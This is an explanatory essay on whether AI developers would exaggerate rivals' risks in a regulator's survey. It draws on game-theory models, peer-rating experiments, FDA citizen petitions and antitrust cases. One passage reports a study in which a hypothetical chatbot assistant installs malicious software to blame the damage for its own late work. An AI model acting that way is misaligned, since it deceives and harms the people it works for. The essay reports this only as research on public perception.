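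People do push a number past a threshold when they have money at stake. Polymarket, a prediction market, offered very short-term yes-or-no contracts on an asset's price. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), holders of these contracts could profit by trading the asset just before the deadline to move the price that decided the payout. Polymarket later switched to an average price over a period, which sharply reduces this manipulation. A regulator could similarly base its decision on several surveys, though a competitor can repeat an exaggerated opinion much more easily than a trader can hold up a price.

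### Could the government correct for the exaggeration?

A government that knew g, w, L and k could subtract 2.5 percentage points from the company's answer. Accounting theorists have studied a very similar situation, in which a manager benefits from a high share price but faces a penalty that grows with the size of any misstatement of the company's value. *Communication games between managers and market* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture slides, works through the simplest case. The manager inflates the report by a constant amount, investors subtract that amount, and nobody is fooled. But the manager has to keep inflating, because investors would subtract the same amount from an honest report. In the AI survey, the government would correct a developer's honest answer of 1% to −1.5%.

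This works only if the investors know what the manager stands to gain. Jiang also discusses a model by Fischer and Verrecchia in which investors don't know this and can correct the report only on average. The government would have the same problem with the survey. If it knew only that g was between 0 and 0.2, the company could be inflating its answer by anywhere from zero to five percentage points. Subtracting the midpoint would leave an error of up to 2.5 points in either direction, which is larger than the 1% risk the survey is meant to measure.

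If the survey offered ranges as answers, the highest range would also be hard to interpret. Kartik shows in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* that when people want to seem high on a bounded scale and exaggerating has a downside for them, some of them give the same highest answers. Several developers might choose "more than 10%" for a rival, and the government could not tell which of them were seriously worried.

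A government might also publish the answers, and many readers would take them at face value. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, studied audiences that mix sceptical and credulous people. The sceptical people work out the truth, while the credulous ones believe the inflated message. In one of their examples, the speaker can lie freely and cares about the audience's average response. The exaggeration is then inversely proportional to the credulous share of the audience, because the speaker has to mislead a smaller group further to achieve the same average. So even if officials learned to discount developers' claims, that would not stop the claims from misleading the public.

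Boutilier proposes cancelling the outside gain instead of correcting the report. The government would reduce the forecaster's payment by whatever the forecaster gained from the decision. In the example above, it would take back $5 million for each percentage point the company reported. The company would then gain nothing by exaggerating. But the government would need to know g for this too. If it assumed 0.05 when the true value was 0.1, half of the inflation would remain.

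Traders in a prediction market can respond to each other's attempts at manipulation, which partly protects the market in a way that a survey is not protected. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, describes an experiment in which half the traders received a bonus for higher prices. They tried to push prices up, but the other traders knew that some people had this incentive and sold to them at lower prices, so the final prices were no less accurate. Similarly, a German party urged its members to buy its contracts in an election market before the 1999 Berlin state election, but this affected the price only temporarily.

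*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), however, presents a model in which later trades only partly undo a manipulation, because some traders treat the manipulated price as information. The model also predicts that markets with fewer traders are easier to manipulate, which is a problem for a market with a few AI developers and a few dozen experts.

Chen and colleagues' theoretical model has only two traders. In their example, a vaccine maker trades in a market on the severity of the next flu season, knowing that the government will order vaccines according to the final price. If everyone knows exactly what the vaccine maker stands to gain, it may still be able to reveal its information by exaggerating so much, at its own expense, that doing so would not be worthwhile without real evidence of a bad season. This stops working when others are unsure whether it has a stake at all and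 the stake may be large. Everyone knows that AI developers compete, but outsiders can only guess how much a particular developer would gain from a particular rival's misfortune.

### Questions about a class of models

So far the survey question has been about one named rival. The sample question in Trout's paper is instead about any AI trained with a given amount of computing power, and the answer sets the fee for every company that trains one, including the respondent.

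If five developers each plan one such run and the same numbers apply, each percentage point that a company adds to its answer raises its own fee by $50 million. It also raises each of four rivals' fees by $50 million, from which the company gains $20 million altogether. The company would therefore lose by exaggerating, and it would understate the risk instead. If it believed the risk was 1%, it would report zero. This fits Trout's expectation that developers who have to pay the fee will be tempted to report too little risk.

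Trout suggests leaving the company's answer out of its own fee. This removes the $50 million cost and keeps the $20 million gain, so the company's best answer rises from 0% to 11%.

| Survey question | Effect on the company's own fee | Answer from a company that believes 1% | Change in each affected rival's fee | Company's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named rival | None | 3.5% | +$125 million | $6.25 million |
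| A class of models, own answer included | −$50 million | 0% | −$50 million | $29 million |
| A class of models, own answer left out | None | 11% | +$500 million | $100 million |

Trout's rule therefore replaces a large incentive to understate danger with a large incentive to overstate it. The incentive to overstate is larger than with a named rival because one exaggerated answer affects four competitors.

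If all five developers do this, each ends up $1.3 billion poorer than if all had been honest. Each fee includes four answers that are ten points too high, so the average rises from 1% to 3% and each company pays $3 billion instead of $1 billion. The rest of the difference comes from what each company gains from its rivals' higher costs and loses in accuracy payments. But no company can improve its position by being honest alone, a situation Trout calls a prisoner's dilemma.

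A question about a class of models can in effect be about one company. If only one developer can afford to train with the amount of computing power in question, everyone else can exaggerate the risk without raising their own fees, even if their answers count. Trout would fix the fee scale until the next survey, perhaps for a year, so a company that planned no large run in that time could also raise the scale for others without paying more itself.

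### What discourages exaggeration

Alarm about one company's AI can spread to the whole industry. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about the use of AI in government services such as deciding who gets disability benefits. Reading about an algorithm's mistake led participants to expect mistakes from another algorithm more than reading about a person's mistake led them to expect mistakes from another person. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI systems as much more alike than human beings.

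*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) found something similar with deliberate wrongdoing. In its first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant installed malicious software so that it could blame the damage for its own late work. Participants who read about a chatbot doing this rated chatbot assistants in general at 3.93 for their tendency to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.74 among those who read about a well-behaved chatbot. This increase was about 60% as large as the increase in the rating of the chatbot itself. Misconduct by a human assistant had a similar effect on ratings of human assistants. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and its misconduct worsened opinions of AIs in general but not of humans in general.

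These studies used invented or reported failures and did not ask people to compare rival companies. Customers who already use both ChatGPT and Claude might find it easier to blame one and trust the other. Still, a company that publicly calls a competitor's model dangerous has to expect some people to become suspicious of its own. In the example with one named rival, exaggeration would stop being profitable if each reported percentage point cost the company $5 million in lost business or stricter rules. The risk of such losses should restrain public accusations more than survey answers, which the government may keep confidential.

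Rules that apply to the whole industry deter exaggeration less reliably. A company may welcome a rule that costs everyone money if it costs competitors more. Hviid and Olczak mention that brand-name drug makers in the United States lobbied in the 1970s for regulation that would disadvantage generic producers. Salop and Scheffman add that even an equal increase in everyone's costs can raise an industry's profits, if new companies can't easily enter and customers have few alternatives. A developer with a large compliance department might therefore exaggerate the danger of AI in general, knowing that the resulting rules would be hardest on start-ups.

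The rival can also retaliate. In the model, the company gains $6.25 million by exaggerating, but it would pay an extra $125 million if the rival responded with the same exaggeration. A 5% chance of provoking an otherwise honest rival into doing so is enough to cancel the gain. If the rival was already exaggerating by 2.5 points, it could double that to punish the company, at a cost of only $6.25 million to itself. But the rival has to find out who gave the inflated answer, which is difficult if the survey is confidential. Over repeated surveys, the threat of retaliation could also lead two companies to understate each other's danger.

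Finally, much of the benefit goes to companies that took no part in the accusation. When one of five developers loses customers, the other four can all gain them. If each gains 10 cents for every extra dollar the rival pays, the three bystanders make $12.5 million each from the accuser's exaggeration, twice what the accuser makes after its accuracy penalty. Each company would therefore prefer that another make the accusation. Each still has a reason to exaggerate, because the formula for the best inflation is the same whatever the others report. But sharing the lost customers among many competitors keeps g low, so a company with only one serious rival has more to gain by exaggerating.

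## Do competitors mark each other down when it pays?

Researchers have compared the ratings that competitors in contests give each other's work with the judgements of people who had nothing to win. Competitors often skewed their ratings in their own favour, but few lied as much as they profitably could have. The simple model of inflation, in which a company exaggerates whenever it gains by doing so, predicts more lying than these studies found.

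### Ratings with money at stake

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, had 160 students work in groups of eight for half an hour, printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and filling them. Afterwards, each student counted the others' envelopes and rated the quality of one envelope from each pile on a scale from 0 to 1. A US Postal Service letter carrier, who had no stake in the result, later also assessed all the envelopes.

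Each student earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. In half the sessions, the most productive student also won $25. Sometimes an experimenter alone decided who had produced the most, and sometimes the other students' ratings counted too.

| Pay | Envelopes made | Letter carrier's count, adjusted for quality | Other students' count, adjusted for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per envelope, no prize | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
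| $25 prize, experimenter alone decides | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| $25 prize, students' ratings count too | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When their ratings could affect the prize, students credited each other with about two fewer envelopes than the letter carrier did, or about a fifth fewer. Without a prize, they credited each other with slightly more than the carrier did, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

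The students in the middle row marked each other down by about one envelope even though their ratings didn't affect anyone's pay. The researchers suspect that competing made the students harsher, perhaps without their realising it, and they attribute about half of the two-envelope shortfall to this. The evidence is thin, since chance would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time. If they are right, though, rivals would still be somewhat biased even under a rule that removed all the profit from exaggerating.

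When their ratings mattered, students systematically undercounted another student's envelopes only if that student had made more than they had. They marked down quality much more freely. The researchers estimate that even a student who had made the same number of envelopes as the rater lost about 0.19 on the quality scale. An AI company's estimate of a rival's danger is more like a quality score than an envelope count, because nobody can check a probability by counting.

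Blatant lies were rare. Reporting zero envelopes for everyone else was the most profitable choice, but only nine of roughly 280 counts in these sessions were zero.

Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, found a similar conflict of interest among people reviewing pictures. The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, by one of the three researchers, describes the game. In each round, the 144 participants drew pictures, submitted them to one of several exhibitions and scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10. They didn't know who drew each picture, but they could tell whether it was competing with their own for the same exhibition.

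Pictures with high scores went on display and earned money. In one version of the game, each earned a fixed sum. In the competitive version, the successful artists shared the reward, so a reviewer gained when a competitor's picture failed. The AI market is closer to this shared reward than to a single prize, since developers divide the customers between them.

Under competition, some reviewers deliberately marked down their direct competitors, and reviewers agreed less with each other. RealKM's *Brain power* (2016) reports that rejections rose by 20%. The researchers then had 620 outsiders rate the pictures independently. Those ratings showed that reviewers had rejected more good work as well as more bad work, so the average quality of the displayed pictures didn't improve. Competition did make the pictures more varied and innovative.

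The fall in agreement would be a nuisance for peer prediction, because an honest respondent could lose money when other people's answers were biased.

### Telling sabotage from honest dislike

A low score may only mean that the rater disliked the work. In a laboratory, researchers can have outsiders rate all the work again, but real competitors' work is rarely that easy to reassess.

Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, found another way to tell the difference. They obtained 38 million ratings from Threadless, a website that held weekly T-shirt design contests and let designers score each other's entries from 0 to 5 stars. Individual ratings stayed secret, and the site showed a design's average only after voting closed. The data cover 511 contests and nearly 75,000 designers between 2001 and 2011.

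Designers often voted in weeks when they had not entered a design. The researchers could therefore compare each designer's votes when competing and when not competing, which accounts for some people being harsh critics. They could also compare the votes each design received from competitors and from non-competitors, which accounts for some designs being bad. If designers were more likely to give zero stars when competing, even after both adjustments, the researchers treated the difference as sabotage.

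Designers choose which contests to enter, which could still distort the comparison, so the researchers also looked at a sudden change in the prize. In 2005, Threadless raised it from $500 to $1,000 and announced the change on the day it took effect. Over the next six months, competing raised the chance of giving a zero by 2.2 percentage points more than it had before. Bystanders' average rating rose from 1.18 to 1.39 stars over the same period, so worse designs can't explain the extra zeros.

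But competing still made designers kinder on average after the prize doubled. It made them 3.7 points less likely to give a zero before the increase and 1.5 points less likely afterwards. The hostile ratings came mainly from good designers rating other good designers.

### Who gets marked down

Riedl and colleagues measured a designer's skill by the average score of their earlier designs. Their estimates imply that the chance of a zero-star rating changes as shown below when the rater is competing. Here, a strong designer averages 3.5 stars and a weak one 1.5.

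| Rater | Rating a strong designer | Rating a weak designer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong designer | +3.8 percentage points | About 0 |
| Weak designer | +1.4 percentage points | −2.5 percentage points |

The increase was about six points among the most skilled designers. Past winners were also much more likely than others to sabotage, and they targeted other past winners.

The researchers describe skilled designers as lenient towards anyone who didn't threaten them, and suggest that this leniency helped them justify the sabotage to themselves. In the figures above, though, strong designers were lenient only towards people who averaged below about 1.5 stars. Weak designers were much kinder to each other.

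Strong rivals make better targets for sabotage because a zero takes more away from a design that deserves four stars than from one that deserves one star, and both take the same few seconds to give. Sabotage also helps every other contestant, so a weak designer who marks down a strong one mostly helps somebody else. Other strong designers are the most likely to benefit.

The envelope students chose their targets in much the same way. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that a student who had made four more envelopes than the person counting would appear to have made only three more. Personal feuds don't explain the pattern on Threadless, because the same two designers rated each other differently depending on whether they were competing for the same prize.

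Secrecy may affect whom raters mark down, however. Riedl and colleagues contrast their results with research on Wikipedia, where editors can see who evaluated whom and give negative evaluations to people who are unlikely to retaliate. An AI developer might mark down its strongest rival in a confidential survey, but might choose a start-up instead if it had to publish its ratings.

### Why most people hold back

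Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert (2024), in *Peer Evaluation Tournaments*, gave people an even simpler opportunity to cheat. They divided 140 participants in Gothenburg into groups of five and gave everyone three minutes to list unusual uses for a piece of paper. Each participant then scored all five answer sheets, including their own, from 0 to 10. The person with the highest total won about $50, and the others received about $5. Participants learned the winner's identification number but never saw anyone else's scores.

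Participants had the best chance of winning if they gave themselves ten points and everyone else zero, but only eight of the 140 participants did this. On average, participants gave themselves 7.1 points and the others 4.3.

The researchers explain this restraint by supposing that people dislike being seen as cheats. In their model, the winner enjoys the prize but suffers in proportion to how much the others think the winner cheated. Losers feel nothing either way. Suppose each point of suspected cheating costs the winner a tenth of the prize's value. One player in a group of five deserves a total of 35 points, a weaker one deserves 25, and anyone who cheats raises their own total to 50. (The model sets no upper limit on a score.)

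The stronger player needs 15 extra points to reach 50, and the weaker one needs 25. The others can't see the individual scores, but they know how often each player cheats. If the stronger player cheats two times in three and the weaker one two times in five, the others suspect each of them of ten points of cheating on average. That much suspicion exactly offsets the pleasure of the prize, so neither player gains by cheating more or less often. The model allows many other outcomes, but in this one nobody is completely honest, and the player with the better work still wins more often because that player reaches 50 more often.

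The model also predicts more cheating when quality is harder to judge. Everyone can see who finishes last in a race, so they would know something was wrong if that person were declared the winner. But if someone wins a creativity contest with dull answers, the others may think the result reflects a difference in taste. Because they allow for honest disagreement, a player can exaggerate more before the suspicion outweighs the prize.

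To test this, the researchers told half the participants before the scoring that everyone would later see an objective creativity score for each player. This score was based on how many answers the player gave, how varied they were and how rarely other people had thought of them, and it didn't affect who won. Görlitz and Sels (2025) analysed the same experiment in *Gender Differences in Performance Evaluations*. Among men, the gap between the points they gave themselves and the points they gave the others fell from 4.6 to 2.4 when they expected the objective scores to be shown. Among women, it rose from 2.2 to 2.7, which could easily be chance.

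This is weaker support than it looks. The reduction was mainly in the scores men gave themselves, and there was only weak evidence that exposure made anyone fairer to their rivals. The difference between men's and women's responses was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for participants' attitudes to cheating.

People may also have rated themselves highly because they sincerely thought their answers were good. Görlitz and Sels later surveyed 274 students at a German university, who gave the same answers a little over 5 points on average. Among participants who didn't expect any objective score, men had given their rivals an average of 3.4 points and women 4.5. So they seem to have marked their rivals down as well as flattering themselves, although the surveyed students may simply have been more generous markers.

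Fear of exposure can't be the whole explanation for the restraint. The other players in Gothenburg knew the winner only by a number, and nobody on Threadless could see who had given which rating. Some people probably just dislike lying. Carpenter and colleagues concluded in the 2010 version of the envelope study, which Dufwenberg and colleagues quote, that sabotage "does not appear to be costless from a psychological point of view". This matters for survey design because a government can make exposure more likely but can't do much about respondents' consciences.

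### How much the ratings still reveal

In Gothenburg, the person with the best answers won 38% of the time, the second-best 30%, the third 19%, the fourth 11% and the worst never. On average, each step up the objective ranking raised the chance of winning by 9.5 percentage points. If every participant had cheated as much as possible, all five would have tied and each would have had a 20% chance of winning, so the ratings contained real information. The best person still lost more often than not, though honest disagreement about creativity must have caused some of those losses. With only 28 groups, the researchers couldn't tell whether announcing the objective scores helped the best person win.

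On Threadless, Riedl and colleagues estimate that sabotage changed which design came top in 12% of contests (25% of close ones) and changed at least one of the top three in 48%. Designers' votes for their own designs changed the winner in only 1.4% of contests, even though three-quarters of designers who could cast such a vote did so, and 97% of those votes were for five stars. Each design could receive only one vote from its own designer, while many competitors could mark it down.

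These effects arose even though competitors gave only about a fifth of the ratings. The typical design had around 250 ratings, most of them from designers who weren't competing that week. A survey of 20 experts that included four of a developer's competitors would have about the same share of raters with a stake in the result, while a survey of developers alone would have no neutral raters to offset them.

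Unfair ratings can also discourage good work. In the envelope study, adding a prize raised average output from 13.7 envelopes to 14.8, but output fell to 12.3 when the other students helped decide who won. Only 60% of students in those sessions said they had expected the others to report their output correctly. The fall disappeared once the researchers accounted for these expectations, which suggests that students worked less hard because they expected to lose credit for their work. But they answered this question after rating each other, so some may have been describing their own behaviour and not what they had expected while working.

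The equivalent for an AI developer would be to spend less on safety. In the inflation model, rivals raise their estimates by the same amount whatever they believe, so a developer still lowers its fee by making its AI safer. But the students in the envelope experiment took the most credit away from those who had done the most. If rivals likewise conceded only part of each safety improvement, a developer would recoup less of its safety spending.

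Expectations also seem to affect honesty. Students who expected the others to count correctly undercounted the others' envelopes by about 0.9 less than students who didn't. Developers who assumed that everyone else was exaggerating might similarly feel entitled to exaggerate.

### From T-shirts to AI companies

The finding that raters target their closest competitors is probably the one that best applies to AI companies. It appeared in both a laboratory experiment and a real market, and it follows from self-interest, which motivates companies at least as much as students. Two developers selling similar products to the same customers should be more tempted to exaggerate each other's danger than that of a small developer with a few specialist clients.

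This bias would be harder to spot in AI than on Threadless. A zero for an excellent T-shirt design looks suspicious. But the strongest commercial rival is often the company with the most capable models, and those may really be the most dangerous, so a regulator would have little reason to suspect a competitor that exaggerated the danger.

The prizes in these studies ranged from $25 to $1,000, while a delayed release or a higher fee could cost an AI company many millions. The doubled prize on Threadless suggests that people cheat more when they have more to gain, but one doubling is weak evidence of what happens when the stakes are 10,000 times higher. Trout's survey would pay people for accurate ratings, as a field trial in India has done, but none of these four studies did. If large enough, such payments should make AI companies more honest than these results suggest.

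It is harder to say whether companies would show the same restraint. An individual who lies feels responsible for the lie, but a company's estimate might pass through researchers, managers and lawyers, none of whom feels fully responsible for the final number. However, any of them who saw the researchers' original figure could leak it or have to disclose it in a lawsuit. AI researchers also move between companies, and might not want a future employer to learn that they had helped to smear it.

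A large legal department would probably stop the crudest lies, such as a false claim that a rival had hidden an accident, but it would have much less reason to object to a pessimistic probability. If the company's researchers put a rival's chance of causing a disaster between 0.5% and 3%, the lawyers could defend 3% as easily as 1%. Most of the exaggeration in the experiments was this moderate, so legal advice might remove little of it.

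Estimating a rival's danger also leaves far more room for honest disagreement than judging the work in these studies did. The students had the envelopes in front of them and Threadless designers could see every T-shirt, but developers can't see most of what makes a rival dangerous. A government also couldn't promise to reveal the true probability of a disaster later, as the Gothenburg researchers promised to reveal the creativity scores. At best, it could have independent evaluators check some of the facts behind an estimate, such as whether the rival had a particular safeguard.

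The method that exposed sabotage on Threadless would be difficult to repeat with leading AI developers, because it depended on designers who competed one week and judged as bystanders the next, and these developers never stop competing. A regulator could still look for sudden changes like the one that followed the doubled prize. If a company's estimates of its rivals rose just after the government increased the fees, and independent experts' estimates stayed the same, the regulator would have grounds for suspicion. It would need to compare estimates of the same models, since a new release might justify a different estimate.

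## How reliable are companies that warn regulators about rivals?

The Threadless designers competed for $1,000 at most. American drug makers can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales when a competitor's product reaches the market, and they can object to that product before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The FDA has rejected most of these objections. Some of the companies were probably stalling, but the rejections alone don't prove it.

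### How drug makers object to a competitor

A company that develops a new drug sells it under a brand name, usually without direct competition until its patents and other legal protections run out. Other companies can then sell generic versions. A generic maker doesn't have to repeat the original clinical trials, but it must show that its version is bioequivalent, meaning the body absorbs the active ingredient at the same rate and to the same extent. Carrier and Minniti, in *Citizen Petitions*, cite research showing that a brand-name drug loses 45% to 90% of its market share within a year of the first generic's arrival.

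Anyone can file a citizen petition asking the FDA to take or refrain from some action. In its petitions, a brand-name company typically questions whether a generic is bioequivalent or asks the FDA to require more tests before approving it. Feldman, Gray and Ashkenazi, in *Empirical Evidence of Drug Companies Using Citizen Petitions to Hold Off Competition*, point out that delaying a generic by five months can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the maker of a best-selling drug. A petition can therefore be profitable even if the FDA eventually rejects it.

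Congress tightened the rules in 2007. Anyone who petitions about a generic drug awaiting approval must certify that the petition isn't frivolous, it includes the unfavourable evidence, and they didn't deliberately put off filing it. The FDA has to answer within 150 days (originally 180), and it may delay the generic because of a petition only if it decides that the delay is necessary to protect public health.

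The FDA can also dismiss a petition without a full review, but only if the petitioner's main purpose was delay and the petition raises no valid issue on its face. In *Five Actions To Stop Citizen Petition Abuse*, Carrier (2018) reports that the FDA had never used this power and attributes this to the high standard of proof.

### What the petitions achieved

Carrier and Minniti examined every petition filed between 2011 and 2015 about a pending generic drug. Brand-name companies made up 92% of the petitioners, and the FDA denied 92% of the petitions it decided. The denial rate depends partly on the researchers' judgement. In 23 rulings, the FDA granted some requests and refused others, and the researchers counted 17 of these as denials because they judged that the FDA had conceded nothing important. In one of those 17, the FDA refused to require any extra tests of a generic eye drug but agreed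 to disclose its own testing methods.

The FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*, the latest in the series, covers a longer period, up to September 2023. Of the 265 petitions resolved since the reform, the FDA denied 71% outright, granted 4% and gave a mixed ruling on 22%. Petitioners withdrew the other 3%. If about three-quarters of the mixed rulings were really denials, as Carrier and Minniti found in their sample, the FDA denied about 90% of the petitions it decided.

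Many petitions arrived late in the FDA's review of the generic. Feldman and colleagues matched petitions from 2000 to 2012 with the generics they might have delayed. After the 2007 reform, 24% came in the last six months before the FDA approved the generic, and 46% in the last year. Approval took about four years on average, so if petitions had been spread evenly over that time, only about 12% would have come in the last six months and 25% in the last year.

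Carrier and Minniti also found that many petitions arrived close to the date when a brand-name drug lost a patent or another protection. Bayer filed one a day before a patent on its contraceptive device Mirena expired. A company with a serious safety concern would have little reason to wait until its protection was about to end, though some late petitioners may have only just learned of the generic or of a problem with it.

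The delay that the petitions caused is harder to estimate. *The Burden on Society from Eleventh-Hour 'Citizen Petitions'* (Feldman, 2020) identifies four petitions that were very likely the last obstacle to a generic. In each case, the FDA approved the generic within one business day of denying the petition, and the generic went on sale within a week. Feldman estimates that these four delays cost society $1.9 billion, or $3.6 million a day. The total is probably higher, since this estimate leaves out petitions that were only one of several causes of delay.

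However, Carrier describes another possible reason for rulings on the same day. The FDA may decide to deny a petition but hold back the announcement until it is ready to approve the generic, so that the brand-name company has no time to sue in between. Both rulings would then fall on the same day even if the petition had delayed nothing. The FDA's own count, by contrast, probably understates the delays. The agency reported only ten delayed approvals between 2008 and 2015, but it doesn't count a delay if it answered the petition within the deadline.

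Petitions have since become rare. The FDA received four in the year to September 2023 and reported that none delayed a generic. The agency suggests that its 2019 guidance may have helped. In that guidance, it explained how it would identify petitions meant to cause delay and warned that it would refer them to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. The number of petitions resolved fell from 21 to 8 in the year after the FDA published a draft of the guidance. The threat of scrutiny may have deterred companies, but the guidance also changed which petitions fall under the 2007 rules, which could account for some of the drop.

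### Why a denial doesn't prove bad faith

The FDA also denies most petitions from people with no competing product to protect. *Petitioning the FDA to Improve Pharmaceutical, Device and Public Health Safety* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2016) examined petitions from individuals, non-profit groups and public officials, and found that the FDA had denied 87% of those it had decided.

| Petitions | Number decided | Share denied |
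|---|---|---|
| Petitions about a pending generic, 2011–2015 | 109 | 92% |
| Pending generic, petition longer than average | 31 | 97% |
| Pending generic, filed within six months of a protection's expiry | 50 | 98% |
| Petitions from individuals, non-profits and public officials, 2001–2013 | 204 | 87% |

The FDA mostly turned these people down because they had too little evidence or because it read the evidence differently. In eight cases it agreed with the petitioner's analysis but thought the requested action wasn't worth the burden or the product's benefits outweighed the risk. The comparison still isn't very flattering to drug companies, because they employ scientists and should be better than an ordinary citizen at judging whether their evidence is strong enough.

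An honest warning about a small risk will also usually turn out to be a false alarm. Suppose a company petitions the FDA whenever it believes a generic has a one-in-ten chance of being defective. If its estimates are accurate, nine in ten of those generics will be fine, and the FDA will probably deny at least nine in ten of the petitions. The petitions might still be worthwhile if a defect could seriously harm patients. The estimated probabilities of AI catastrophes are much smaller, so nearly every accurate warning would look wrong afterwards.

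Some petitions have raised valid concerns. In 2011, two companies asked the FDA to limit potentially harmful impurities in new oxycodone painkillers. The FDA refused several of their requests but agreed that manufacturers must either meet specific limits or show that the impurities were unlikely to cause cancer or genetic damage.

Another company, Biovail, was partly right about a competitor, Impax, that accused it of abusing the system. In December 2005, Biovail asked the FDA to require extra tests before approving any generic version of Wellbutrin XL, an antidepressant. Impax had applied to sell one. Its lawyer, Czaban (2006), called the petition "objectively baseless" in *Comments of Impax Laboratories, Inc. In Opposition to Biovail's Citizen Petition* and urged the FDA to take action against Biovail for filing it.

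The FDA approved Impax's generic in December 2006 and soon began receiving reports that patients who had switched to generics found them less effective. According to FDA's *Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release 300 mg Bioequivalence Studies* (2013), the agency eventually paid for its own study of 24 volunteers. In 2012, the results showed that Impax's 300 mg tablet didn't release the drug at the same rate or to the same extent as Wellbutrin XL, and Impax took it off the market. A year later, the FDA found that a second of the five approved generics wasn't equivalent either.

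The FDA had approved all five after tests on the 150 mg tablets, assuming the 300 mg tablets would behave the same way. Biovail had asked for four other kinds of evidence, including data on the effect of alcohol, but by Czaban's account it hadn't asked for a direct test of the 300 mg tablets. Biovail was right that the FDA needed more evidence, but it doesn't seem to have identified the problem.

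Repeated denials are better evidence of bad faith than a single denial. Teva filed eight petitions between 2008 and 2015 against generic versions of Copaxone, its multiple sclerosis drug, and the FDA denied them all. Teva may have sincerely believed the drug was too complex to copy. But a company concerned only about safety should have become less confident after several denials, or found better evidence.

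A baseless drug petition hurts the generic maker mainly by causing delay, because the FDA examines each petition and can reject it. A survey of AI developers that averages everyone's answers would give a baseless estimate the same weight as a careful one, and the government couldn't check the estimates with a study of 24 volunteers. The drug petitions are a closer guide to what would happen if a regulator held up AI models while it investigated rivals' complaints. A five-month delay could use up much of a model's useful life, even if the regulator eventually dismissed the complaint.

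### When surgeons judge a competitor

Hospitals often ask doctors to review each other's work, because few other people are qualified to do it. In a small town, the reviewers may also be the doctor's competitors. Patrick v. Burget, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1988, began in Astoria, Oregon, a town of about 10,000 people with one hospital. Most of the hospital's medical staff belonged to a private practice, the Astoria Clinic. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon, worked at the clinic for a year, turned down a partnership and opened his own practice.

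The clinic's doctors then sent him almost no patients. In 1979, one of its partners complained that Patrick had left a patient with a newly hired associate, who left the patient unattended. The hospital passed the complaint to the state medical board, where another partner chaired the committee that investigated it and drafted a letter of reprimand. The board retracted the letter after Patrick went to court. Two years later, a surgeon from the clinic asked the hospital to end Patrick's right to practise there, and the hospital began proceedings. The partner who had made the original complaint chaired the hearing, and Patrick resigned before it reached a decision.

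A jury awarded Patrick $650,000 on his antitrust claims, and the judge tripled the award. An appeals court threw out the verdict. It found substantial evidence that the clinic's doctors had acted in bad faith, but held that they were immune because Oregon law required hospitals to review their doctors. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that immunity because no state official had the power to check whether the hospital's decisions were justified.

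The first complaint against Patrick was about a real incident. The clinic's doctors could harm him without inventing anything, because they could choose whose mistakes to pursue. An AI company could similarly report only true facts while examining one rival's failures closely and overlooking the same failures elsewhere.

By 1988, Congress had already changed the law for later cases because doctors feared being sued for criticising colleagues. The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 protects reviewers from paying damages if they make a reasonable effort to find the facts, give the doctor a fair hearing, and reasonably believe that their decision is justified and will improve care. Courts presume that reviewers met these conditions unless the doctor shows otherwise. In Austin v. McNamara (1992), a federal appeals court held that the test was objective, so a reviewer's hostility didn't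 matter if the decision was reasonable.

The act treats informants and judges differently. A competitor can give information to a review panel without risking damages, unless the information is false and the competitor knows it. But one way a hospital can ensure that its hearing counts as fair is to keep direct competitors off the panel. An AI regulator could likewise let developers report what they know about a rival and have independent experts estimate the danger.

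### Would the law reach an exaggerated probability?

Suppose an AI company's researchers estimate a 1% chance that a rival will cause a disaster, but the company tells the government 3.5%, the most profitable answer in the earlier model of exaggeration. An antitrust suit by the rival would probably fail if the company acted alone and had little market power, because antitrust law mainly covers agreements between companies and attempts to gain or keep a monopoly.

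Even a dominant company would have a strong defence in the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases. In the 1961 case, railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign to get laws passed against truckers. The court held that antitrust law doesn't punish people for asking the government to act, even if they want to hurt a competitor. The 1965 case confirmed that this protection covers efforts to influence government officials. An answer to a government survey isn't quite the same as a petition, since the government asks for it, but a court might well protect it too.

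The doctrine doesn't protect a sham. The Supreme Court set out a test for sham lawsuits in 1993, and courts have also applied it to drug petitions. A claim is a sham only if no reasonable person could expect it to succeed and its real purpose is to hurt a competitor through the process itself, for example through delay and legal costs. An estimate of 3.5% would probably pass as reasonable if independent experts' estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%. Even if the estimate were dishonest, the company would want the government to believe it and raise the rival's fee, and the exception is aimed at people who don't care whether they win.

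Drug makers' opponents have struggled to prove that petitions are shams, even when many have failed. Carrier and Minniti note that a federal appeals court rejected one such claim in 2016 because it didn't accept that a petition must be a sham if the FDA denies it on the day it approves the generic. In 2017, the FTC sued the owner of ViroPharma, which had sent the FDA 24 petitions and 22 other filings about a single drug. The courts dismissed the case without deciding whether the petitions were a sham, because they had ended years before the FTC sued and the law it relied on covered only current or imminent violations. In *The Innovation/Access Tradeoff, Part 1000*, Carrier supports a bill that would give the FTC clearer authority over abusive petitions.

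A company has less protection when it gives its opinion to a private body. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head, also decided in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. They argued that they were really influencing governments, which routinely adopted the association's code as law. The Supreme Court refused to protect them. A developer that exaggerated a rival's danger to a privately owned insurer, such as the mutual Trout favours, might also lack protection.

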